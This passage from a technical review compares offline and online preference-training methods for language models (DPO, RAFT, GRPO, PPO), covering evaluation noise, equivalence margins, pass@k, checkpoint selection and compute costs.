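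A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports win rates against human summaries, with GPT-4o as judge. At 1.4 billion parameters, offline DPO won 49.7% of comparisons after one pass and 52.2% after two. An online stage after the first offline pass raised the win rate to 59.3%, so extra training steps don't explain the gain.

Some evidence also suggests that judging summaries is the easier task. When reward models chose the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy chose about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

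### Removing the difference

If this explanation is right, the online advantage should shrink when judging becomes as hard as answering. Swamy and colleagues tried two ways to create this condition.

They first made answering easier by asking for two-word summaries, which leave the policy almost no later words to plan for. If there were only one choice to make, the policy's probabilities would follow directly from the rewards. GPT-4o supplied the preference pairs for this task and judged the results.

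The other test kept ordinary summaries but made judging harder by using ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary that the model isn't given. A reward model would practically need the reference summary to predict this score well, and a policy that had it could output it directly, so judging is no easier than answering.

| Task | Offline DPO | Online DPO after offline DPO | Change |
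|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries (win rate) | 49.7 | 59.3 | +9.6 |
| Two-word summaries (win rate) | 21.9 | 23.2 | +1.3 |
| Summaries scored by ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 | −0.002 |

The advantage nearly disappeared in both tests. A second offline pass raised offline DPO's ROUGE-L score to 0.358, so its earlier score was not the highest possible.

These results suggest that parity should appear on tasks with very short answers, such as labeling a message or choosing from a list, and on tasks where judging an answer requires as much knowledge as producing one. The ties on factual questions fit the second category, since a reward model can't detect a wrong date without having learned the right one. Long proofs, programs and agent tasks should show larger gaps. Swamy and colleagues explicitly predict this for agent tasks, but OffSeeker can't test the prediction because it lacks a matched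 online run.

If the explanation is right, the gap should also vanish with unlimited preference data, because the pairs would then determine the best policy on their own. On summarization, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the team varied the amount of data up to the full dataset. They take this to mean that even the full dataset is far too small, which is plausible but leaves the prediction untested.

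### The task, the reward or the starting model

In the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, offline DPO achieved a similar share of online DPO's gain on chat and mathematics, even though chat training used a learned reward model and mathematics training used a program. The share was between 44% and 56% on the three mathematics tests and 46% on Arena-Hard, a chat test. On AlpacaEval 2, also a chat test, it was 24% with the default judge and 46% with an older version of GPT-4.

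There is stronger evidence that the reward matters, because Ivison and colleagues changed it while keeping the tasks and the starting model the same. These are average scores over all six categories, using UltraFeedback as the preference data:

| Training | Tülu 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.0 | 64.1 |
| PPO, reward model the same size as the policy | 62.2 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 62.8 | 65.8 |
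| PPO, 70B reward model, with added mathematics and code prompts | 62.4 | 58.9 |

(One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better than PPO on Llama 3, but the scores show the opposite for the first two PPO runs.)

With the larger reward model, PPO's lead over DPO grew from 1.2 to 1.8 points on Tülu 2 and from 0.8 to 1.7 on Llama 3. The improvement on Tülu 2 was mostly in mathematics, where GSM8K rose from 53 to 58, while AlpacaEval 2 rose by only 0.6 and coding fell slightly. When prompts unlike the reward model's training prompts were added, PPO fell 5.2 points behind DPO on Llama 3. Its reasoning score dropped to 40.6, compared with 58.6 for the SFT model. This was a single run, and the same change did little harm to Tülu 2, but it shows how a reward model that fails on new prompts could make offline training look better.

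A reward model's general accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well PPO will perform with it. Training the 13B reward model on a broader mix of data raised its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but PPO's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. Presumably, the reward model needs to be able to rank the policy's own answers to the prompts used in training.

The starting model's success rate should matter too. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers will include both right and wrong ones about 8% of the time. If training on other problems raises the success rate to 10%, a new group will include both about 57% of the time, but a fixed dataset still has only the original answers. Offline training is therefore at the greatest disadvantage on problems that become solvable during training. Chaudhry's results fit this, since GRPO gained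 most on the hardest third of the test.

Parity is likely when the starting model almost always succeeds at a task or almost never does. On safety, the starting model was already so good that neither method could add much. If the model never succeeds, online training may also have nothing to learn from. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward called VeriFree, which produces no learning if the model has almost no chance of reaching the known answer. Even in the ordinary mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, the model got all its answers right or all of them wrong on about half the sampled problems, so the training step skipped those problems.

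The two tests by Swamy and colleagues can't fully separate these causes. Two-word summaries make planning easier, but they also leave far fewer possible answers, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. ROUGE-L makes judging as hard as answering, but it does so by making an accurate reward model almost impossible to train. Both tests therefore fit the simpler view that online training helps when the reward is accurate on new answers and the policy still has good answers to discover.

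That view fits most of the evidence here, though no single study establishes it. To test it, researchers could take one set of mathematics problems and group them by how often the starting model solves them. They would then train models on each group with offline and online DPO, using either a correct checker or one that is wrong 10% or 20% of the time. If the online advantage changed with the success rate and the error rate while the task stayed the same, the type of task would matter much less than it appears to.

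## Metrics, noise and how close counts as a match

Most published ties between offline, filtering-based and online training are based on scores that look close in a table. Whether close scores count as a match depends on how big a difference would matter, how much the scores would change if someone repeated the experiment, and which metric was used, because some metrics give almost any two competent models similar scores.

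### Testing for a match

An ordinary significance test checks whether the observed difference would be surprising if the true difference were zero. A nonsignificant result doesn't establish that there is no difference, though researchers often read it that way, because the study may have been too small to detect one, as Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists. For example, a comparison on only 20 questions could easily find no significant difference between two training methods even if one were better.

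Evidence for a match needs an equivalence margin $m$, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The researcher then tries to reject two possibilities, that one method is better by at least $m$ and that it is worse by at least $m$. With an observed difference $d$ and its standard error SE (the typical size of the chance error in $d$), a large sample passes at the 5% level if

$$\frac{d+m}{\text{SE}} > 1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{d-m}{\text{SE}} < -1.645$$

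This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, $d \pm 1.645\,\text{SE}$, lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$. Together with the usual 95% interval, it gives four possible results:

| | 90% interval inside the margin | 90% interval crosses the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval includes zero | Match | Undecided |
| 95% interval excludes zero | Real difference, but too small to matter | Real difference, possibly large enough to matter |

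*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a difference of 0.4 points between two training methods, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.1, which counts as a match if the margin is two points. GRPO's 10.9-point lead in Chaudhry's experiment, with an interval from 6.7 to 15.1, is clearly a real difference. On *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models did detectably better in one language, but by no more than 4.8 points, well inside the margin of 10.

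The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, or any near-tie can be counted as a match. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, fixed a margin of 0.3 on a seven-point quality scale in advance, then calculated how many prompts the test needed. A 95% interval of ±0.11 required 220 prompts, and ±0.05 would have required about 1,100.

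A 10-point margin would be too wide to be useful for comparing training methods. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO led offline DPO by only 5.0 points on Math500. A 2-point margin would be more sensible on that benchmark.

### RAFT++ and GRPO on Math500

On Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, Xiong and colleagues report 80.2 for RAFT++ and 81.3 for GRPO, so $d$ is 1.1 points in GRPO's favour. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas needed to judge this gap. For a score $p$ based on one right-or-wrong answer to each of $n$ problems,

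$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives 1.78 points for RAFT++ and 1.74 for GRPO. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{1.78^2 + 1.74^2} = 2.49$. The 95% interval would then be 1.1 ± 4.9, or from −3.8 to 6.0. The data would be consistent with a clear win for either method.

That is a worst case, because both models answered the same problems. Some problems are hard for both, which moves the two scores together and leaves the difference alone. Analysing the difference problem by problem takes account of this:

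$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(A,B)}$$

The results table doesn't give the correlation, but Wang (2025) measured paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. With one answer per problem, the paired standard error is usually about as large as a single model's standard error, which is 1.78 here.

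Xiong and colleagues also averaged 16 answers per problem, which reduces only the error from which answers the models happen to sample. The rest of the error comes from which problems the benchmark happens to contain. On Math500, Wang found that the error from the choice of problems is typically less than half the error from sampling. If it is exactly half, the total of 1.78 is made up of 0.80 from the problems and 1.59 from sampling, because the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total. Averaging 16 answers divides the sampling error by four, to 0.40, which lowers the total to 0.89.

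| Analysis | 95% interval for GRPO's lead | Margin must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, one answer per problem | −3.8 to 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | −2.4 to 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Paired, 16 answers per problem | −0.6 to 2.8 | 2.6 |

Even the last row would establish a match only within three points, not two. If the methods really are equal, the benchmark would need about 3,400 problems with 16 answers each to have an 80% chance of showing a match within one point. The last two rows are estimates from typical pairs of models, and the per-problem results would give exact figures.

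Smaller benchmarks are much noisier. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing the comparison and averaging over several answers per problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. The 2024 AIME competition has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each on small mathematics benchmarks and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeats. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Xiong and colleagues left AIME out because its results were too noisy.

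Greedy decoding doesn't eliminate the noise. Miller warns that a lower temperature can turn sampling noise into extra variation between problems, which averaging can't remove. Greedy decoding also isn't perfectly repeatable. When Chaudhry re-evaluated the same trained models on a different machine, test scores changed by up to 2.3 points.

### One training run per method

The ±1.7 interval in the last row describes two finished models and doesn't include how much their scores would change if the team retrained both with different random seeds. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained standard value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size with different seeds, and found that accuracy varied sharply at every size. PPO relies on such a model, so a single PPO run may be unusually lucky or unlucky. GRPO has no value model, but its results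 vary too. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, three GRPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.44 points in their average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

If RAFT++ and GRPO each varied that much on Math500, training variation would add about 0.6 points of error to the gap between them, widening the interval from ±1.7 to about ±2.1. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation, and it can be far larger elsewhere. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. By then they had built five more training sets to try to improve accuracy, and every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the effect of the seed. They calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs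 per method.

Using the same seeds for both methods helps show whether a gap is consistent. *The Illusion of Diversity* compares its method with GRPO at two model sizes and three seeds. The gain was between 1.9 and 2.4 points in all six pairs, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation. In *QLPO* (2026), two methods averaged 68.7 and 69.0 over three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4, so the order could easily reverse with other seeds. Repeated training on a fixed benchmark doesn't measure the error from the choice of problems, and a full interval needs to include both that error and the variation between training runs.

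### How a metric can hide or create a gap

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and both RLHF and DPO can make answers longer. If two methods are equally good but one produces longer answers, and the extra length adds 0.5 to the judge's log-odds of preferring it, that method will win 62% of comparisons. If the method with shorter answers is better by the same 0.5, the two will tie.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how answer length affects win rates by asking the same GPT-4 model to be brief or to give plenty of detail. The model's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The paper's correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the two models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then calculates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. With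 the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%, so it removes most of the bias.

A team can also correct for length during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, subtract a penalty $\omega$ per token from the reward when they train the policy. In DPO, this puts an extra term inside the sigmoid:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta + \omega(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

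$\Delta$ is still the difference between the two log-ratios. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens longer and $\omega$ is 0.002, the extra term is 0.4, and the initial push towards that answer falls by about a fifth. The extra term accounts for part of the preference as a preference for length, so the policy learns less from it.

Scores also bunch together near the top of a scale. Two methods that beat the starting model 95% and 97% of the time look almost level, but under the Bradley-Terry model the second would beat the first in 63% of direct comparisons. Chaudhry's accuracy results show the same compression. On easy problems, the untrained model scored 92% and every filtering and GRPO arm scored between 92% and 97%, although GRPO was far ahead on hard problems. Comparing the methods directly or using a harder test would avoid this.

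Averaging across benchmarks can cancel gaps as well as dilute them. GRPO leads RAFT++ by 1.1 on Math500 and 0.6 on Minerva Math but trails by 1.1 on OlympiadBench, so the two differ by only 0.2 on average. For Olmo 3 Think 7B, DPO and RL differ by 0.8 points on average, though DPO leads by 4.4 on code and trails by 6.9 on IFEval. Kaplan found a similar problem when testing ways to run a model faster. One shortcut lowered ratings by 0.7 points on English prose but by 2.5 on multi-step mathematics, where correct answers fell from 19 of 27 to 6.

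A judge that shares preferences with the source of the training labels can also give misleading results. In the extreme case, the judge is the reward model itself. In Gulcehre and colleagues' translation experiments, a second Grow step raised reward by 5.3 points, but human raters preferred the model without it. The overlap is milder when GPT-4 both labels the preference pairs and judges the finished models, as it did for Tülu 2 on AlpacaEval. This setup favors methods that match GPT-4's preferences more closely, whether or not people prefer their answers.

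A second judge from another model family is a useful check. Kaplan had a Claude model rate every answer and a Gemini model rate a random 29% of them. The two judges' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80, and both put the conditions in the same order. This agreement gives some support to the Claude ratings, but two judges can still share a bias, such as one toward long answers. Human raters or a program that checks the answers would give more independent evidence.

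### One attempt or many

In mathematics and code, papers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, this is $1-(1-p)^k$, averaged over all problems. A benchmark with two problems is enough to show how much the choice of $k$ matters:

| | Problem 1, per attempt | Problem 2, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@8 |
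|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 99.6% |
| Model C | 90% | 90% | 90% | nearly 100% |

A and B tie at pass@1, and B and C nearly tie at pass@8. C is the best choice for someone who needs one reliable answer. If a program can pick out the correct answer from eight attempts, B is almost as good as C and much better than A.

Training to raise pass@k can lower pass@1. It weights each problem's gradient by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. For $k = 10$, the weight is 6.3 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and practically zero for one it solves 90% of the time. If learning the hard problem makes the model worse at the easy one, pass@1 can fall even as pass@10 rises. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) constructs a two-problem case in which this happens.

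*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering and GRPO on grade-school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and three seeds per method. The filter kept the shortest correct answer out of eight.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 57.1 | 91.0 | 97.2 |
| GRPO | 63.4 | 91.4 | 96.9 |

GRPO clearly leads at pass@1, but the methods look level at pass@8 and pass@32. Rath and colleagues don't call this equivalence, because their experiment could have missed a difference of 2 to 3 points at those values of $k$. A ceiling effect can't fully explain the lack of a clear lead at higher $k$, because the same pattern appeared on hard MATH problems, where even pass@16 stayed below 67%. On those problems, GRPO led clearly at one and two attempts but not at four or more.

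On those hard problems, filtering scored about 3 points below the starting model at up to four attempts, while GRPO did not differ detectably from it. GRPO's lead over filtering therefore reflects filtering's decline rather than a detectable gain by GRPO.

Chaudhry's experiment had a similar result. Average accuracy at temperature 1.0 rose from 42.5% before training to between 70% and 77% after GRPO. But with 64 attempts at each of 100 problems (pass@64), the untrained model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%. GRPO had made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, and that improvement does not show up in pass@64.

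Online training can raise pass@k too. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved a 7-billion-parameter model on recent programming problems by about 10% at every $k$ up to 1,024. The baseline was an SFT model trained on a stronger model's answers, so the result doesn't show how filtering the model's own answers would have done.

Filtering and online training may differ partly because filtering discards wrong answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on correct answers quickly raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large $k$, while training only on wrong answers preserved pass@k at large $k$. Using both, with the reward for correct answers cut to a tenth, tied with PPO for the best pass@1 on MATH and did best at every $k$ up to 64. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable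 Rewards* (2025) got a weaker result. With its Qwen model, training only on wrong answers matched a standard online method on pass@32 but did not beat it.

The effect on variety isn't consistent either. Xiong and colleagues saw entropy fall faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, but Rath and colleagues saw it rise under filtering and fall under GRPO. Their models, filters and training lengths all differed, so neither result can safely be treated as a general rule.

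Training noise persists at large values of $k$. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), three GRPO runs differed by 1.1 points at pass@1 on AIME, but their pass@256 scores were 43.3, 47.8 and 44.4. Comparing one run per method could therefore show a gap of several points at pass@256 even if the two recipes were identical.

### Which checkpoints to compare

The same two training runs can produce a tie or a win for either side, depending on when the researchers measure them. Here is an invented example, with KL in nats:

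| Step | Method A: score | Method A: KL | Method B: score | Method B: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 20 | 72 | 10 |
| 200 | 79 | 30 | 77 | 15 |
| 300 | 76 | 40 | 79 | 20 |

A leads by 3 points at step 100, and B leads by 3 at the end. Their best checkpoints tie at 79. When both are at a KL of 20, B leads by 4.

RAFT++ and GRPO crossed over like this in real runs, with RAFT++ learning faster at first and falling behind later. RAFT++ also moved away from the starting model faster early on, so a comparison at equal KL would make its early lead look smaller. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, Reinforce-Rej and GRPO reached almost the same best accuracy, 56.4 and 56.3, but Reinforce-Rej did so with a smaller KL from the starting model.

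Comparing methods at equal KL, as Tang and colleagues did, works well when drift itself is a concern, for example because the model might lose other skills. For a team deciding what to release, comparing the best checkpoints is more relevant, since the team can release an earlier checkpoint instead of the last one. Comparing at the end of training suits a fixed recipe that will run without close monitoring, but it penalizes methods that peak early and can also penalize slow methods if training stops too soon.

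Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set inflates its score, because the highest of several noisy results is usually a lucky one. Suppose each evaluation has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the low end of what Hochlehnert and colleagues found. The highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints will score 7.7 points too high on average, and the higher-scoring of two will score 2.8 points too high. A method with ten saved checkpoints would then appear to beat an identical method with two by almost 5 points on average.

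Selecting on separate validation problems avoids this, as long as both methods get the same number of tries. Chaudhry avoided it more simply by evaluating every run at its last step. Another option is to average neighbouring checkpoints. In one comparison of two training runs on software tasks, Wang averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints, and the gap rose from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

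## Comparing methods at equal compute

Two methods can reach the same score with very different amounts of compute. Meta gave lower compute as one reason for choosing DPO over PPO. Most of the comparisons so far matched training steps, prompts or KL instead of compute. "Equal compute" can also mean several things, and the definition used affects which method looks better.

| Budget made equal | What it leaves out | Methods it favours |
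|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Generating and scoring answers | RAFT and SFT on best-of-n winners, which sample many answers and train on few |
| Number of answers generated | Repeated training on the same answers | Offline methods that make many passes over their data |
| GPU-hours | The cost of collecting labels | Offline DPO on existing pairs, and any method with well-optimized software |
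| Wall-clock time | The number of GPUs | Methods whose work is easy to spread over many machines |
| Preference labels | Nearly all computation | Online training with a reward model, which can score any number of new answers |
| Tuning runs | The cost of each run | Methods with few sensitive settings, such as DPO |

The advantage on labels reverses if a person or a paid AI judge has to rate every new answer. Giving both methods equal tuning compute favours DPO even more than giving them an equal number of runs, because a team can try many DPO settings with the compute needed for one PPO run.

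Some studies equalize the amount of training data instead of compute. *Humanline* (2025) trains offline and online DPO on about the same volume of data, and its online version samples new answers in rounds because sampling at every step is slower and takes more compute. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of fresh answers, but it doesn't count the compute used to generate them.

### Counting operations

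A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations to process one token, and about $6N$ to process it and update the weights. Suppose that every answer has $L$ tokens and that the policy, reward model and reference model are the same size. Ignoring the prompt and the extra cost of attention over long texts, these are the costs per prompt in units of $NL$:

| Method | Generate | Score | Run reference model | Train | Total |
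|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a ready-made pair | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| DPO, generating and scoring the pair | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| RAFT, keeping the best of 16 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 6 | 70 |
| DPO on the best and worst of 16 | 32 | 32 | 4 | 12 | 80 |
| GRPO with 16 answers | 32 | 32 | 32 | 96 | 192 |

With the compute GRPO uses on one prompt, a team could run DPO on 12 ready-made pairs. DPO loses most of this advantage if the team has to choose each pair from 16 new answers, and it then uses slightly more compute than RAFT. PPO uses about $20NL$ of compute per answer, because it also runs and trains a value model.

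The totals are lower in mathematics and code, where a program checks the answers using almost no compute. RAFT then needs $38NL$, and GRPO needs $128NL$ if it drops the KL penalty, as many recent recipes do. GRPO needs more almost entirely because it trains on 16 answers instead of one.

This accounting helps interpret Chaudhry's comparison of GRPO with one round of filtering. On the easy and mixed prompts, both methods generated the same number of answers but did very different amounts of training. By Chaudhry's count, filtering trained on 47.2 million tokens on the easy prompts and GRPO on 12.4 million, because filtering made several passes over its data. Filtering therefore used at least two and a half times as many total operations as GRPO, not counting its tuning runs, and still finished 8.4 points behind. On the mixed prompts, GRPO trained on more tokens than filtering, 23.0 million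 against 15.9 million, and its lead was about the same. Extra compute therefore probably doesn't explain GRPO's lead.

### Why generation takes so long

Generation often takes most of the running time, but operation counts don't reflect this. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the weights from memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight, reading the 16 gigabytes of weights takes an NVIDIA H100 about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.016 milliseconds. So the GPU spends most of its time reading weights unless it generates hundreds of answers at once. In training, the whole answer already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens in parallel.

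Answers also vary in length, so if every GPU has to wait for the last answer in a batch, one long answer can hold up the whole run. Lambert notes that with long reasoning or many tool calls, most of the compute can sit idle until the slowest answer is finished.

He and colleagues timed several online methods on the helpfulness task, using two GPUs and four answers per prompt:

| Method | Minutes per batch |
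|---|---|
| Repeated SFT on the best of four | 11.79 |
| RLOO | 12.69 |
| GRPO | 12.85 |
| PPO | 14.10 |

GRPO with four answers should take about 2.2 times as many operations as SFT on the best of four ($48NL$ against $22NL$). He et al. measured a difference of only 9%, presumably because generation and other shared work took up most of the time. A team that already samples online may therefore save very little by switching to a filtering loss. PPO's overhead of about 20% is probably lower than usual, since its value model had 1.5 billion parameters and the policy had 7 billion.

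### What Tülu 3's training cost

Lambert and colleagues published the running times for Tülu 3, which are among the most useful public figures on the cost of a full recipe:

| Training run | Hours | GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 8B | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| DPO, 70B | 19 | 64 | 1,216 |
| Reward model, 8B | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| RLVR, 8B | 65 | 8 | 520 |
| RLVR, 70B | 60 | 48 | 2,880 |
| RLVR, 405B | 46 | 256 | 11,776 |

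The RLVR figures are somewhat higher than the compute used to train the released models, because the team released checkpoints from before the end of each run. The DPO figures exclude the compute used to create the preference pairs.

DPO and PPO with a learned reward model give the most direct comparison because they used the same prompts. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes and DPO about 4 hours on one. With eight GPUs per node, that is 448 GPU-hours against 32, a ratio of 14. PPO's average score was also slightly lower, so on this evidence DPO was a much better choice for a team with a limited budget. These figures leave out collecting the preference pairs, but that doesn't bias the comparison much because PPO's reward model needed the same pairs, as well as its own training run.

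The difference in operations explains only part of the ratio of 14. The settings list 300,000 answers for PPO, or about 6 million $NL$. The final DPO run took 10 hours for 271,000 pairs, so a 4-hour run probably covered about 108,000 pairs, or 1.7 million $NL$. PPO therefore used about 3.5 times as many operations. This estimate is rough, since the answers may have differed in length, but it suggests that slow generation and idle GPUs made PPO use several times more GPU time than its arithmetic required. Better software could save some of that time without changing the algorithm.

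### A short online warm-up, then offline DPO

Verma and Ravindran (2026), in *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, make one of the strongest recent claims for offline training at low compute. They first run GRPO on a model for a small number of steps, then freeze the resulting model and have it write eight answers to each of 1,500 mathematics problems. For each problem with both right and wrong answers, they pair one of each. Finally, they use DPO to train a fresh copy of the original model on these pairs.

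The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a single A100 GPU and five random seeds. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with GPU-hours in parentheses.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 45.8 |
| Offline DPO, no warm-up | 56.2 (2.2) | 47.1 (2.6) |
| 150 GRPO steps, then DPO | 62.4 (3.8) | 46.4 (4.5) |
| 500 GRPO steps, then DPO | 58.5 (10.4) | 49.4 (11.4) |
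| 1,000 GRPO steps, then DPO | 57.6 (20.8) | 47.9 (21.8) |
| GRPO only, 2 answers per prompt | 51.6 (26.6) | 46.1 (27.2) |
| GRPO only, 4 answers per prompt | 53.2 (52.2) | 47.5 (54.2) |

On Qwen, a short warm-up followed by DPO beat GRPO by 10.8 points. According to the abstract, this used about a quarter of GRPO's compute, but the hours in the table imply about a seventh. The hours are also hard to reconcile with each other, because the table lists 20.8 hours for 1,000 steps of GRPO followed by DPO, but 26.6 hours for 1,000 steps of GRPO alone. If GRPO steps took as long as the combined runs imply, the saving is still large, at about fivefold.

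The GRPO baseline is a bigger problem. With the same Llama model and benchmark, and almost the same starting score, Lanchantin and colleagues reached 58.1 with GRPO and 53.7 with offline DPO. Verma and Ravindran's GRPO run with two answers per prompt gained only 0.3 points, and even their best Llama result, 49.4, is well below the other study's offline score. GRPO can therefore score much higher with this model, but Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 H200 GPUs, so their result doesn't show what it could do in four GPU-hours.

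The Qwen scores look low too. In the Tülu 3 evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 69.9 on MATH without further training, higher than any trained version in Verma and Ravindran's study. That evaluation used worked examples in the prompt and a different selection of problems, but those differences can't easily explain a 20-point gap from the study's 49.1. A length limit or a strict answer format may have lowered the study's scores. If so, part of DPO's gain may have come from teaching the model to finish its answers in a form the checker could parse.

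Verma and Ravindran give likely reasons for GRPO's poor result. They capped its answers at 384 tokens, which cut many of them off, so sound reasoning was marked wrong. DPO's answers could run to 512 tokens for Qwen and 896 for Llama. GRPO also had only two or four answers per prompt. With two answers and a success rate of $p$, both are right or both are wrong with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is at least one half for any $p$. Such pairs give GRPO no reward difference to learn from, so in the two-answer case at least half of its generation was wasted on average.

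The paper attributes the benefit of the warm-up to the quality of the pairs. The number of pairs stayed between 680 and 708 for all warm-up lengths, but the share of usable problems with three to five right answers out of eight rose from 33.9% with no warm-up to 36.3% after 150 steps. Across the six warm-up lengths, this share had a correlation of 0.37 with the final score. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the explanation is plausible but has little support so far.

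The study is good evidence that a small, badly constrained GRPO run can be a poor use of a few GPU-hours. Its best recipe on both models begins with online training, so the study isn't evidence that fixed data can replace it. A stronger test would allow GRPO larger groups and longer answers, and run it at several budgets, starting at about four GPU-hours.

### Asynchronous training

Much of the extra GPU time in online training is spent waiting, and asynchronous training reduces this waiting. *DORA* (2026) describes one such system, in which each reinforcement learning step generates answers, computes rewards and reference probabilities, and then updates the model. A synchronous system finishes all the answers before it starts the update, while an asynchronous one runs generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs.

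The answers are then slightly out of date, because the policy has changed since the generating GPUs received their copy. *DORA* lets an answer lag behind the current policy by at most $K$ versions. Tülu 3's RLVR runs used a simple form of this, always training on the second most recent batch of answers.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues compared two designs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). One generates a large batch and makes several updates from it before generating again. The other, PipelineRL, generates continuously and sends new weights to the generating GPUs after every update, even if they are in the middle of an answer. It pauses training only if training gets too far ahead of generation, and a limit of eight updates worked best. Both designs approached a similar final score, but PipelineRL needed much less compute because fewer GPUs sat idle.

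*Part II* (2025), which describes the ROLL Flash training system, warns that stale answers can also bias the updates and make training unstable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace the problem to the ratios that correct for staleness, because a few answers can get very large ratios and dominate the update. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight on answer $i$. With 64 equal weights it is 64, but if one weight is 50 and the other 63 are 1, it falls to about 5.

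Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and choose a baseline that minimizes noise. On a long task involving tool use, their method performed as well as synchronous training and ran 2.5 times as fast. On mathematics and general reasoning, training stayed stable even with answers up to 128 steps old.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) goes further and reports that a simple off-policy method equals or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and code while needing fewer samples. Lanchantin and colleagues similarly found that DPO did about as well on mathematics with answers refreshed every 100 updates as with answers refreshed at every update, so answers apparently don't have to be perfectly fresh. But these methods all keep replacing their data. Their success weakens the compute argument for offline training, because a team can keep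 most of the benefit of new answers without making every GPU wait for them.

Choosing prompts more carefully also reduces the compute needed. *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* describes a method that identifies prompts offering the policy little to explore and drops them before generating answers. With 20% of the training data, the method ran 1.85 times as fast as GRPO on the full data for AIME 2024 and 1.66 times as fast for AIME 2025.

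### Score as a function of compute

A comparison at a single budget can't show which method would win at a larger one. Khatri and colleagues therefore fit a curve to each run:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used, $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. The run has made half its total gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises. A method can look good at a small budget because it learns quickly or because its ceiling is high, but only a high ceiling keeps helping as the budget grows.

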